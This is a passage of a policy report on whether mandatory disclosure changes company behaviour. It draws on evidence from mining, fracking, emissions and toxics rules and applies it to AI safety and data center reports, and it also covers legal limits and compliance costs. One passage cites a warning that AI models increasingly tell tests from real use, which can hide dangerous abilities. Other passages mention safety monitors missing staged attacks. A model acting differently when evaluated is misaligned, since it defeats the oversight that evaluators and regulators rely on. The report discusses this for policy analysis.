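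Concentrations of salts typical of fracking wastewater fell by 9% to 14%, although the drop in one of the four, bromide, was generally not statistically significant. *Internalizing Externalities through Public Pressure* (2023), another version of the paper, gives a range of 9% to 17%. The salts did not fall significantly where companies drilled only conventional wells, which the rules did not cover. Pollution usually peaks three to six months after drilling starts, and this peak shrank by 22%. Spills also became less common. Companies drilled only slightly fewer wells, so most of the improvement came from companies handling wastewater more carefully.

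Bonetti and colleagues took the salt levels from water monitoring stations. Companies never had to report those levels, so they could not have produced the improvement by filling in a form differently.

They also found that public pressure grew soon after the rules began, as local newspapers wrote more about fracking's environmental effects, local campaign groups gained volunteers, and protests became more frequent. Salt levels fell further in counties that had a local newspaper or an environmental group. These counties may differ from others in ways the researchers could not measure, but fracking disclosure is still the closest precedent for a public report on a data center.

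### Greenhouse gases from plants and companies

In 2010, thousands of American industrial plants had to start measuring their greenhouse gas emissions and reporting them to the Environmental Protection Agency. The agency first published the figures in January 2012. Canadian plants had disclosed their emissions since 2004, so Tomar (2023), in *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking*, used those plants as a comparison group. After publication, the American plants' emissions fell by 7.9% relative to the Canadian plants'.

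Tomar attributes the cuts to managers comparing their plants with their rivals'. Plants that looked worse than their peers later cut emissions more, and differences within industries narrowed by 20% to 31%. The effect was larger where a plant's senators favored action on climate change, which suggests managers were worried about future laws. Tomar found no strong evidence of pressure from investors, customers or the public.

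Emissions did not fall significantly while the plants were reporting only to the EPA. This finding is less certain than the main one because Tomar had to estimate the plants' emissions before 2010. The finding matters for AI because so many of the new reports go only to officials. The main result is also limited because plants certify their own figures without outside verification, and the EPA had taken no enforcement action when Tomar wrote.

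*The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) uses better data to study a British rule. Since 2013, UK companies listed on major stock exchanges have had to publish their total emissions in their annual reports. Their European plants already reported verified emissions to a public register under the EU's carbon market. The study used that register to compare these plants with those of listed companies elsewhere in Europe. The UK companies cut their emissions by about 8% more, with no significant change in their gross margins. As with the mines, most of the facts were already public, but before the rule readers had to add up each company's plant emissions themselves.

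Witney (2026), in *Do Climate Disclosure Mandates Help Decarbonise the Economy?*, reviews four studies of the British rule and is more cautious. One study estimates a 16% cut in emissions, while another, of 139 companies, found only limited evidence of large reductions. Witney concludes that emissions fell and stayed lower, but that companies probably made the easiest cuts once and could not repeat them every year. The studies suggest, but do not prove, that the rule caused the reductions, and nobody knows whether companies were responding to investors, cost savings or their competitors.

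### The Toxics Release Inventory

The Toxics Release Inventory, a public register that Congress created after the Bhopal disaster, is often cited as disclosure's greatest success. Reported releases of the chemicals it originally covered fell by almost half between 1988 and 1999. It is hard to tell how much of that fall disclosure caused, because the reporting requirement began everywhere at once, leaving researchers no similar exempt plants for comparison, and there are no comparable figures from earlier years. Other laws were also tightening. At petroleum refineries, much of the fall in toxic emissions seems to have been a by-product of ordinary limits on other pollutants.

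The figures are also in doubt, because more than 21,000 facilities report their own releases. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the reported reductions in air emissions with readings from the EPA's pollution monitors, which did not always show a similar drop. Monitors also pick up pollution from traffic and other sources, so a mismatch does not prove that a particular plant cheated.

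Their other test compared the first digits of the companies' figures with Benford's law, which says that in many natural sets of numbers, about 30% begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% with a 9. Invented or carelessly estimated numbers often do not fit this pattern. The figures for lead and nitric acid did not fit it, which suggests that plants were not reporting these two heavily regulated chemicals accurately.

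Later evidence on the accuracy of companies' reports is mixed. *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* (2014) applies the same law and finds that companies' lead figures became more accurate after a new EPA rule in 2001. But Oil and Gas Watch, an advocacy outlet, reports that researchers found refineries had understated their benzene emissions by up to 28 times. Errors can also make a plant look worse than it is. ProPublica journalists once found an apparent major pollution scandal in the EPA's data, then discovered that it was not true.

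### Where disclosure disappointed

Los Angeles County began making restaurants display hygiene grades in 1998. The economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie compared the county with the rest of California and concluded in 2003 that the grades had cut hospital admissions for food poisoning by 20%. Their finding became one of the best-known results in research on disclosure.

In 2019, Daniel Ho and two colleagues used more data to re-examine the claim that restaurant grading had reduced illness, and found that it did not hold up. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state shortly before grading began, so illness there would have fallen anyway. The same apparent effect showed up in nearby counties that had not changed their grading. Enforcing a disclosure rule can also take officials away from more serious offenses, as *The Limits of AI Data Transparency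 Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes, citing earlier work by Ho on restaurant grades.

The UK's Modern Slavery Act shows what can happen when a law requires companies to disclose almost nothing. Since 2015, companies that operate in the UK and have annual turnover of at least £36 million have had to publish a yearly statement on what they do to keep forced labor out of their businesses and supply chains. A company can comply by stating that it has done nothing. The law sets no fines, and although a minister can ask a court to order a company to publish, no minister is known to have done so. A 2019 government-commissioned review estimated that about 40% of the companies covered were not complying at all. The government did not open a central register until 2021, and researchers who tried to collect statements from company websites could not retrieve about 30% of them.

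The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider think such failures are typical. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, they argue that a disclosure law works only if legislators choose the right facts to disclose, companies present them clearly, and readers notice, understand and use them. Each step is difficult, and most people face too many disclosures to read even the good ones. Shen and colleagues give the example of a US home loan, which can come with 50 different disclosure forms.

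This argument is convincing for documents aimed at ordinary consumers. Few people will read a 200-page system card before choosing a chatbot. It is weaker against the mining and fracking rules, because a few investors, reporters or campaigners read the information and put pressure on the companies, so most people did not need to read it.

### What separated success from failure

Mandatory disclosure seems more likely to change what companies do when readers can count an outcome and link it to a named site or company, some of those readers can act on it, and someone other than the company can check it.

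| Disclosure | What someone could count | Who or what it named | Who acted | Outside check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine safety | Citations and injuries | Mines and their owners | Investors | Government inspectors | Injuries down 13% |
| Fracking | Spills and salt in streams | Each well and its operator | Local press and campaigners | Water monitoring stations | Salts down 9–14% |
| US greenhouse gases | Tons emitted | Each plant | Managers of rival plants | Electronic checks by the EPA | Reported emissions down 7.9% |
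| UK greenhouse gases | Tons emitted | Each company | Unclear | Verified plant data | Emissions down about 8% |
| Toxics inventory | Pounds released | Each plant | Company managers, among others | Air monitors, for some chemicals | Large reported fall, real size uncertain |
| Restaurant grades | Inspection score | Each restaurant | Customers | Government inspectors | No reliable evidence of less illness |
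| Modern slavery statements | Usually nothing | The company | Few | None required | Little sign of change |

Seven cases cannot prove that these four conditions cause success, and restaurant grades met all of them. But the conditions are a reasonable guide to which parts of an AI disclosure law are most likely to work.

#### A countable outcome

A town could see within a year or two whether water use, peak power and generator hours had fallen. It could not check the effects on electricity bills and on jobs elsewhere in town in the same way, because those have to be estimated.

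AI safety has no similar yearly count, because the disasters these laws aim to prevent are rare. Suppose 12 developers each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster every year, and a disclosure law halves that chance. The probability of no disaster in ten years would be 30% without the law and 55% with it. Ten years without a disaster would therefore be only weak evidence that the law worked.

Companies could instead report near misses or test results. The mining rule used a similar substitute, mainly publicizing citations, and injuries fell too. Nobody has shown that a better score on an AI safety test leads to fewer real incidents. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, warn that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. A count of near misses can make a company look less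 safe than it is, because the count can rise when the company gets better at noticing them.

There is even less evidence on the effects of publishing plans, such as a long-term safety strategy. Witney points out that the 2013 British rule did not require companies to describe their plans for adapting to climate change, so its results cannot show what publishing a plan would do. The closest precedent is the set of planning rules for toxic chemicals that 14 US states adopted in the 1990s. Factories had to review their operations and write internal rules for reducing pollution, but the states set no strict reduction targets. Data on about 31,000 plants suggest that these rules had a measurable positive effect. That is encouraging for safety frameworks, which also let companies choose their own rules. But factories and regulators could measure progress in pounds of chemicals, and AI developers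 have no comparable unit for the risk of losing control of a model.

#### A named site

A local report meets this condition only if the public can see the figures for each data center. Neither California's new data center law nor the planned federal survey would make those figures public. Tomar found that plants did not cut emissions when they reported only to the EPA, which suggests that these rules will put little pressure on individual sites. Officials could still use the data to plan power lines or write stricter rules.

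For safety disclosures, the equivalent of naming a site is naming the developer or model. Published frameworks and transparency reports already meet this condition, but California's yearly summary of incidents will not. If one developer caused eight of ten reported incidents, its customers and investors would not learn that from the summary.

#### Readers who can act

Disclosures about data centers attract the same kinds of readers as disclosures about fracking wells did, including local reporters, campaign groups and officials who grant permits. But a fracking company continues to need local goodwill because it keeps drilling new wells, whereas a data center may need most of its permits only once, unless its owner wants to expand.

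Disclosure may also help some towns more than others. Over the first 26 years of the Toxics Release Inventory, reported releases fell everywhere, but they fell much more in high-income areas. A poor county with no newspaper may need its state regulator to act on a company's report.

Few ordinary users could judge a safety framework, but regulators, large customers and rival developers could. Tomar's study suggests that rivals may be the most important readers, because managers can learn from a competitor's methods and be embarrassed by its results. However, AI companies could copy weak practices as easily as good ones, and some frameworks let a company relax its safeguards if competitors do without them. Safeguards are also harder to compare than the emissions in Tomar's study, where lower was clearly better, so two safety teams may honestly disagree about whose safeguards are stronger.

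#### An independent check

Utility meters provide an independent check on the water and electricity use that companies report. Exhaust is harder to verify because companies often estimate what their generators emit, as many plants do for the toxics inventory. De Marchi and Hamilton's results are a good reason to install air monitors at the edge of a large data center instead of relying on its owner's calculations.

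Few people outside an AI company can check its safety claims in this way. The Illinois audit will help from 2028, but mainly by checking whether a company followed its own rules. Experience with toxic chemicals suggests that companies' reported figures could improve before anything else does. A law that rewarded low incident counts without giving anyone access to the logs would make this more likely.

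### Three fallacies about AI data disclosure

Shen and colleagues published the most direct criticism of AI disclosure rules in January 2026. They do not oppose transparency, and two of them, Rishi Bommasani and Kevin Klyman, helped create the Foundation Model Transparency Index. They argue that rules requiring developers to summarize their training data, such as those in California's AB 2013 and the EU's AI Act, have three gaps.

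The specification gap is the difference between what a law is meant to achieve and what it requires companies to disclose. For example, AB 2013 requires a developer to state whether its training data includes personal information. But someone who wants to know whether a model was trained on their medical history would need to search the data, and no current rule gives them that right.

The enforcement gap arises when nobody makes sure that companies comply or that their disclosures are true. Enforcement has been weak for food labels, which AI policymakers often hold up as a model. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of sampled products misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later abandoned random sampling, and it won only two court injunctions over misleading labels between 1998 and 2008. AB 2013 puts no agency in charge of enforcement. A developer may even be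 better off ignoring the law, because admitting that it used copyrighted books could cost far more in lawsuits than the penalty for not disclosing.

Even an accurate and useful disclosure may not change what companies do. Readers may not understand it, or may have no better product to switch to. Companies may also change the label instead of the product. When the United States began requiring food labels to list sesame as an allergen, more products listed it, partly because companies were less likely to be punished for listing sesame unnecessarily than for leaving it out.

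#### Does the argument apply to safety and local reports?

The specification gap applies to safety disclosure. Whether SB 53 requires enough disclosure depends on its purpose. The summaries it requires are not enough for outsiders to judge whether a model is dangerous, but the published framework comes much closer to what the law needs to hold a company to its own rules. Local rules can have the same gap. California's data center law leaves out water use, so it cannot help a town protect its water supply.

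Safety disclosure is easier to enforce than training-data disclosure, because SB 53 names an enforcer and sets larger fines. But Shen and colleagues' doubts about state officials' expertise apply to safety too. Companies may also have a similar incentive to stay silent, because a frank account of a model's dangers could help someone sue them. Local impact disclosure is easier to enforce because regulators can check much of what companies report against their utility bills.

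The impact gap matters less for SB 53 than for AB 2013, because a company must follow its safety framework even if no customer reads it. The sesame problem still applies, since a developer could warn of every possible risk for every model, leaving readers unable to tell which model was dangerous.

Shen and colleagues recommend that legislators choose a clear purpose, require a standard format, and write for journalists, researchers and nonprofits who can explain the results to everyone else. The fracking study supports the last recommendation. A legislature could start by writing down the decision a disclosure should inform and the minimum information needed to make it. For a town deciding whether to allow a fourth building, that might be the site's highest daily water use last summer. For a regulator deciding whether to investigate a developer, it might be how many staged attacks the developer's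 monitors missed in a test designed by someone else.

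## What legal limits and costs would such duties face?

In the United States, the First Amendment limits what a legislature can make a company publish, because it restricts laws that compel speech as well as laws that suppress it. Courts usually accept a duty to report plain facts about a company's own operations. They are much more suspicious of a duty to publish forecasts or opinions on a contested subject, so requirements to report on AI safety are harder to defend than requirements to report on local impacts. Congress could also override state disclosure laws, and companies object to the expense and the loss of secrecy.

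### Three tests for compelled speech

Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests that courts apply to a law of this kind.

| Test | When it applies | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* review | Commercial speech that is purely factual and uncontroversial | The duty is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome |
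| Intermediate scrutiny | Other commercial speech | The duty directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary |
| Strict scrutiny | Most other compelled speech | The duty is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |

Most disclosure laws survive the first test but few survive the third, so the judge's choice of test can decide a case. In *Zauderer* (1985), a lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require that disclosure. Judges disagree about how far the *Zauderer* test extends beyond misleading advertisements.

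It has also become harder to show that a fact is "uncontroversial". The Supreme Court narrowed the term in 2018, in a case about notices at crisis pregnancy centers, and courts have since struck down cancer warnings for two chemicals because scientists disagreed about the risk. Experts disagree at least as much about catastrophic AI risk. A law that made every developer post a warning of catastrophe on its website would therefore be vulnerable to a similar challenge, but none of the three state safety laws requires such a warning.

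### Where courts have drawn the line

Courts may strike down statements that legislators require companies to make, as one did with the conflict-minerals rule. In 2012, the SEC told listed companies to investigate whether minerals in their products had financed armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and some had to state that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". A federal appeals court in Washington rejected that statement in 2014 and again in 2015. It objected that companies had to describe their products as morally tainted, and that the government had no good evidence that the label would reduce the violence. The court left the duty to investigate and report in place.

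In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the social media company X challenged a California law that required platforms to report how they handled subjects such as hate speech and misinformation. In 2024, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, applied strict scrutiny and blocked the reporting requirement. According to Sokhansanj and Arnold, the judges suggested that a state could still make a platform publish its terms of service and existing moderation policies. California settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce the disputed reporting provisions.

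The most important recent ruling concerns climate. On November 9, 2026, a divided Ninth Circuit panel decided a challenge by business groups to two California laws, SB 253 and SB 261. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) sets out the result, which split the reports into three groups:

- **A company's own emissions, and those from the energy it buys.** The court treated these as commercial speech, because they are facts about the company's operations that matter to investors. The duty probably passes intermediate scrutiny, so companies had to file their first reports by November 10.
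- **Emissions by suppliers and customers.** The court found these too remote from the company's own business to be commercial speech. The duty probably fails strict scrutiny.
- **Reports on climate-related financial risk.** These probably fail too. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that companies would have had to predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and judge how climate change should affect their strategy.

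The ruling was preliminary, and a lower court must now decide whether the duty on suppliers' emissions can be separated from the rest of SB 253. If it can't, the valid part may be struck down with the invalid one. Legislators who want both a water figure and a long-term safety plan would be wise to put them in separate laws, or at least state that one remains in force if the other is struck down.

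In the remaining case, which is about AI itself, xAI sued to block AB 2013, California's law on training-data summaries. A federal judge refused to block it in March 2026. According to a passage of the ruling reproduced on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), he reasoned that the law gives the public information it needs to decide whether to use a model. But he applied intermediate scrutiny rather than the more lenient test, and thought it too early to decide whether the law demands more than necessary. He also saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit. MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reports that California argued there in July that facts helping consumers choose are "classic commercial speech".

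### A water figure, a risk assessment and a long-term plan

A data center's monthly water use looks much like a company's own emissions. It is a measured fact about the past, and a company can report it without taking a position on anything. Water used to generate the site's electricity is comparable to emissions from purchased energy, and the Ninth Circuit also allowed mandatory disclosure of those. Water used by the factories that made the site's chips would be closer to suppliers' emissions, and a legislature should probably leave it out of the requirement.

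The court allowed emissions reports partly because investors use them. That reasoning applies less well to a town's water figure, which is mainly for neighbors, who are not buying anything from the company. A state could answer that the site buys water from the town and often receives a tax break, so residents are also doing business with the company. The state could also make disclosing the figure a condition of the tax break, although a company might challenge that too.

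A risk assessment contains both facts, such as "the model completed 3 of 100 dangerous tasks", and judgments, such as "the remaining risk is acceptable". In June 2026, Akerman thought the Illinois disclosures looked more like facts, because developers would describe the protocols they had adopted and the incidents that had occurred. The climate ruling makes that less certain, because an estimate of the chance that a model will help someone build a weapon is, like a climate-risk report, a prediction about uncertain future events. The Ninth Circuit has also blocked a California law that required online services to assess the risk of children seeing harmful content. Those assessments were for state officials, so sending a report only to a regulator does not necessarily avoid the problem.

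California would have a decent defense of SB 53. Developers summarize work they have already done under frameworks they wrote themselves, and the state does not tell them what to conclude. Preventing mass death is also a stronger interest than informing investors about the climate. But if a court applied strict scrutiny, California would have to show that no less restrictive measure would work.

Of the three, a compulsory long-term safety plan is the most exposed to legal challenge. To write one, a company has to forecast what its systems will be able to do and judge how much risk is tolerable, which is close to what the Ninth Circuit disliked in SB 261. A legislature could reduce the legal risk by requiring companies to disclose facts, such as how much computing power goes to safety research and who can order a pause. For the rest, it could require a company to publish the plan it already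 has or state that it has none, as the *X Corp.* judges suggested for moderation policies. This would not make a company write a plan, but a leading developer's admission that it had none would be informative.

Evidence that disclosure works can also decide a case. WilmerHale notes that the Ninth Circuit relied on studies in which mandatory reporting cut emissions by about 7% to 8%, close to the findings of Tomar and of Downar and colleagues. The state had no such evidence for suppliers' emissions and lost. The state also failed to show that companies routinely misled the public about the climate. A state defending a water reporting requirement could cite the fracking study, but nobody has comparable evidence for the disclosure of safety frameworks.

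These rulings do not bind federal courts in New York or Illinois, and the Supreme Court may still change the tests. The Ninth Circuit suggested that California could regulate emissions directly instead of making companies discuss climate risk. If courts strike down safety-report requirements for similar reasons, states that still want to act may regulate what developers can release, which companies may find more burdensome.

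Akerman expects two further challenges to the Illinois law and thinks both would probably fail. A company could argue that terms such as "expert-level assistance" are too vague, but courts tolerate more vagueness in civil rules than in criminal ones. It could also argue that the law burdens trade between states, because a developer cannot run one safety program for Illinois and another for Ohio. The Supreme Court has urged "extreme caution" before striking down a state law on that ground if the law treats in-state and out-of-state companies alike.

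### Could Washington override the state laws?

Congress can preempt state laws by passing a federal statute that displaces them, but a president cannot do this alone. President Trump's December 2025 executive order instead put pressure on the states. According to CSIS, it created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. It also directed the Commerce Department to look for state laws that may unconstitutionally compel AI developers to disclose information, and asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules.

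In March 2026, the White House sent Congress short recommendations for a national AI law that called for light regulation and for preempting "cumbersome" state laws. The administration's position shifted somewhat after Anthropic restricted its Mythos model in April because of the model's hacking ability. Officials considered requiring a government review before release, but the order they issued in June made it voluntary.

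The Justice Department's best-known intervention so far was its support for xAI's suit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. The state repealed the law before it took effect and passed a narrower one. Akerman notes that the governor had doubts about the original law from the start, so the suit may not have been decisive. No court appears to have ruled on the safety laws of California, New York or Illinois. Those laws would be harder to challenge because they do not regulate what a developer's models may say, and because both OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois law.

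Supporters of preemption usually argue that companies cannot cope with a patchwork of state rules. This argument has some merit where states set different deadlines for incident reports, but a company can meet them all by meeting the shortest. The three laws also let a developer comply through an equivalent federal standard once state officials designate it. In Illinois, a company that chose this route and then broke the federal rules would still violate state law, so the state's attorney general might be able to enforce those rules even if federal officials chose not to.

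The Congress that convenes in January 2027 is unlikely to preempt state AI laws without imposing federal duties. Democrats will control both chambers, and even a Republican Congress dropped a ten-year moratorium on such laws in 2025. But Democrats cannot pass a strong federal law on their own, because they would need President Trump's signature or two-thirds of each chamber. A compromise might preempt state laws in exchange for federal disclosure duties. Whether the public would benefit depends on details such as whether the federal law kept Illinois's audits.

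Disclosure of local impacts is less exposed to federal preemption, because the December order told officials not to propose preempting state laws on data center infrastructure, apart from general reforms to permitting. A state that required both safety plans and water figures in one statute could lose that advantage.

#### The Illinois clause on local governments

States can also override their own local governments. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the Illinois law makes the regulation of frontier models "an exclusive power and function of the State". California's SB 53 also displaces local rules, but only those on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. New York's law does not address the subject.

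The Illinois clause probably doesn't reach ordinary rules for data centers. A noise limit or a duty to report water use regulates a building, and would apply equally if the computers inside stored bank records. A town would have a weaker case if its rule covered only data centers that train AI, since a developer could argue that the rule in effect regulates AI. The town almost certainly could not require a safety framework as a condition of a building permit. Illinois residents who want one document covering both subjects would need the state to require it.

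### Trade secrets and help for attackers

The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include large technology companies, objects even to laws that allow redactions. CCIA's *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025) argues that developers should be exempt from disclosing confidential information, instead of having to justify each redaction. xAI claims that AB 2013 violates both the First and Fifth Amendments, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta*. The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking property without compensation, and a trade secret can count as property.

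That claim is not hopeless, but companies have lost a similar one. In 2025, the Ninth Circuit ruled for Oregon in a case over a law that requires drug companies to report pricing information. The court treated the reports as commercial speech, according to its summary, which the drug industry's trade group attached to a Supreme Court petition (PhRMA, 2026). The judges also declined to hold that publishing a trade secret in the public interest is always an unlawful taking.

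Layered disclosure would address much of the objection. The public would get a summary with the main figures, and a regulator or auditor would get the full text.

| Subject | What the public sees | What only a regulator or auditor sees |
|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons | The result, the threshold and who ran the test | The questions and the model's answers |
| Monitoring of AI agents | The share of staged attacks that the monitors missed | How the monitors work and which attacks got through |
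| Electricity | Monthly use and peak demand | Hourly demand and the layout of backup power |
| Water | Monthly use, highest day and source | The design of the cooling system |

An attacker would learn little from the middle column, because knowing that monitors missed 12% of staged attacks is not much use without knowing which ones. A rival might learn something from peak demand, but less than from the utility filings, permits and aerial photographs that often exist anyway.

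Under the right-hand column, a government office that collected every developer's unredacted tests would be an attractive target for spies. Officials could reduce that risk by reading the most dangerous material on the company's premises. The public also has to trust whoever reads the full text, which makes layered disclosure a much better arrangement in Illinois, where an auditor will see the originals, than in California, where officials may need a subpoena to see them.

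### What compliance would cost

Opponents often describe the costs as large without giving a figure. *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws* (Stempel, 2026) reports that business groups made this complaint about the state's climate laws. CCIA makes it about audits of AI developers. CCIA has also advertised a "$600 billion AI abundance dividend" from preempting state laws, but that figure concerns state AI regulation in general and doesn't measure the cost of a safety report.

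More specific estimates exist for parts of the work and for comparable rules. Brundage and colleagues estimate that audits would cost from $300,000 to several million dollars a year. In 2024, the SEC estimated that its climate disclosure rule would cost companies from under $197,000 to over $739,000 a year on average over the first decade. It later stopped defending the rule in court. Before its conflict-minerals rule took effect, the agency expected it to cost about 6,000 companies a total of $3 billion to $4 billion initially, or roughly $500,000 to $700,000 each. That rule was expensive because companies had to trace minerals through long supply chains, whereas AI developers and data center operators would mostly be reporting on themselves.

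If a developer hired 20 people at $300,000 each to write its reports and paid $1 million for an audit, it would spend $7 million. That is 1.4% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and 0.014% for one with $50 billion. A site report should cost even less, because the operator can copy most of the figures from bills and permits. If a company holds back a release to finish the paperwork a safety law requires, the delay may hurt it more than the expense, but no state makes a developer wait for anyone's approval.

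### Small firms and the revenue threshold

For a start-up with $10 million in revenue, the same $7 million would be ruinous. This is the main argument for applying the full duties only to companies with revenue above $500 million. The argument against this threshold is that a model's danger does not depend on its developer's sales. CCIA complains that small developers can build models as risky as those of large ones, and that other companies can make a model less safe by modifying it after its release. This complaint seems inconsistent with CCIA's objection to the burden, since covering small developers would impose that burden on more companies. Governor Newsom also argued that small models can be dangerous when he vetoed SB 1047.

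But a developer with little revenue can still have plenty of money. At $2 an hour for a chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, the 10^26 operations that define a frontier model would cost about $140 million. A developer that can pay for that can also pay for an audit. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, raised billions of dollars from investors before it had a product to sell. A test based on spending or money raised would cover such a company but exempt a small start-up that adapts someone else's model. CSIS notes another solution in Europe, where the AI Act allows officials to designate a smaller model individually if it poses a systemic risk.

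### A reason not to look

A duty to report dangers can discourage a company from looking for them, because it cannot report a danger it has not found. The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell made this argument about product risks in 2012. Companies have more reason to run tests if they may keep bad results to themselves, although the public then learns less from each test.

Suppose a safety test costs Larkmoor AI, the invented developer, $2 million and has a 20% chance of revealing a serious flaw. Fixing the flaw early would save the company $30 million. Publishing the flaw would cost it $50 million in lost sales and lawsuits.

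| Who learns of the flaw | Expected value of the test to Larkmoor |
|---|---|
| Nobody outside the company | 20% × $30 million − $2 million = $4 million |
| The public | 20% × ($30 million − $50 million) − $2 million = −$6 million |
| Only a regulator, at a cost of $10 million | 20% × ($30 million − $10 million) − $2 million = $2 million |

With public reporting, Larkmoor does better by skipping the test, even though the flaw is worth fixing. SB 53 partly protects against this by requiring a developer to carry out the tests it commits to in its framework. But the developer can remove a test from the framework if it publishes a justification, and it never has to add a test.

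A law could require a minimum set of tests, so that a company cannot avoid disclosing bad results by not testing. That works for known dangers, but regulators do not know which tests to require for unexpected ones. For those, a company could send early findings to a regulator first and publish them after it has had time to fix the flaw, as in the last row of the table. Lighter penalties also help. Since the 1990s, the EPA has reduced or waived part of its fines for companies that find their own violations, report them promptly and correct them.

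The problem is milder for local reports. A data center that buys water from the town must have a meter, but it can choose not to measure noise at its fence or exhaust from its generators. This is easier to fix than it is for AI, because a permit can require the operator to install the instruments.
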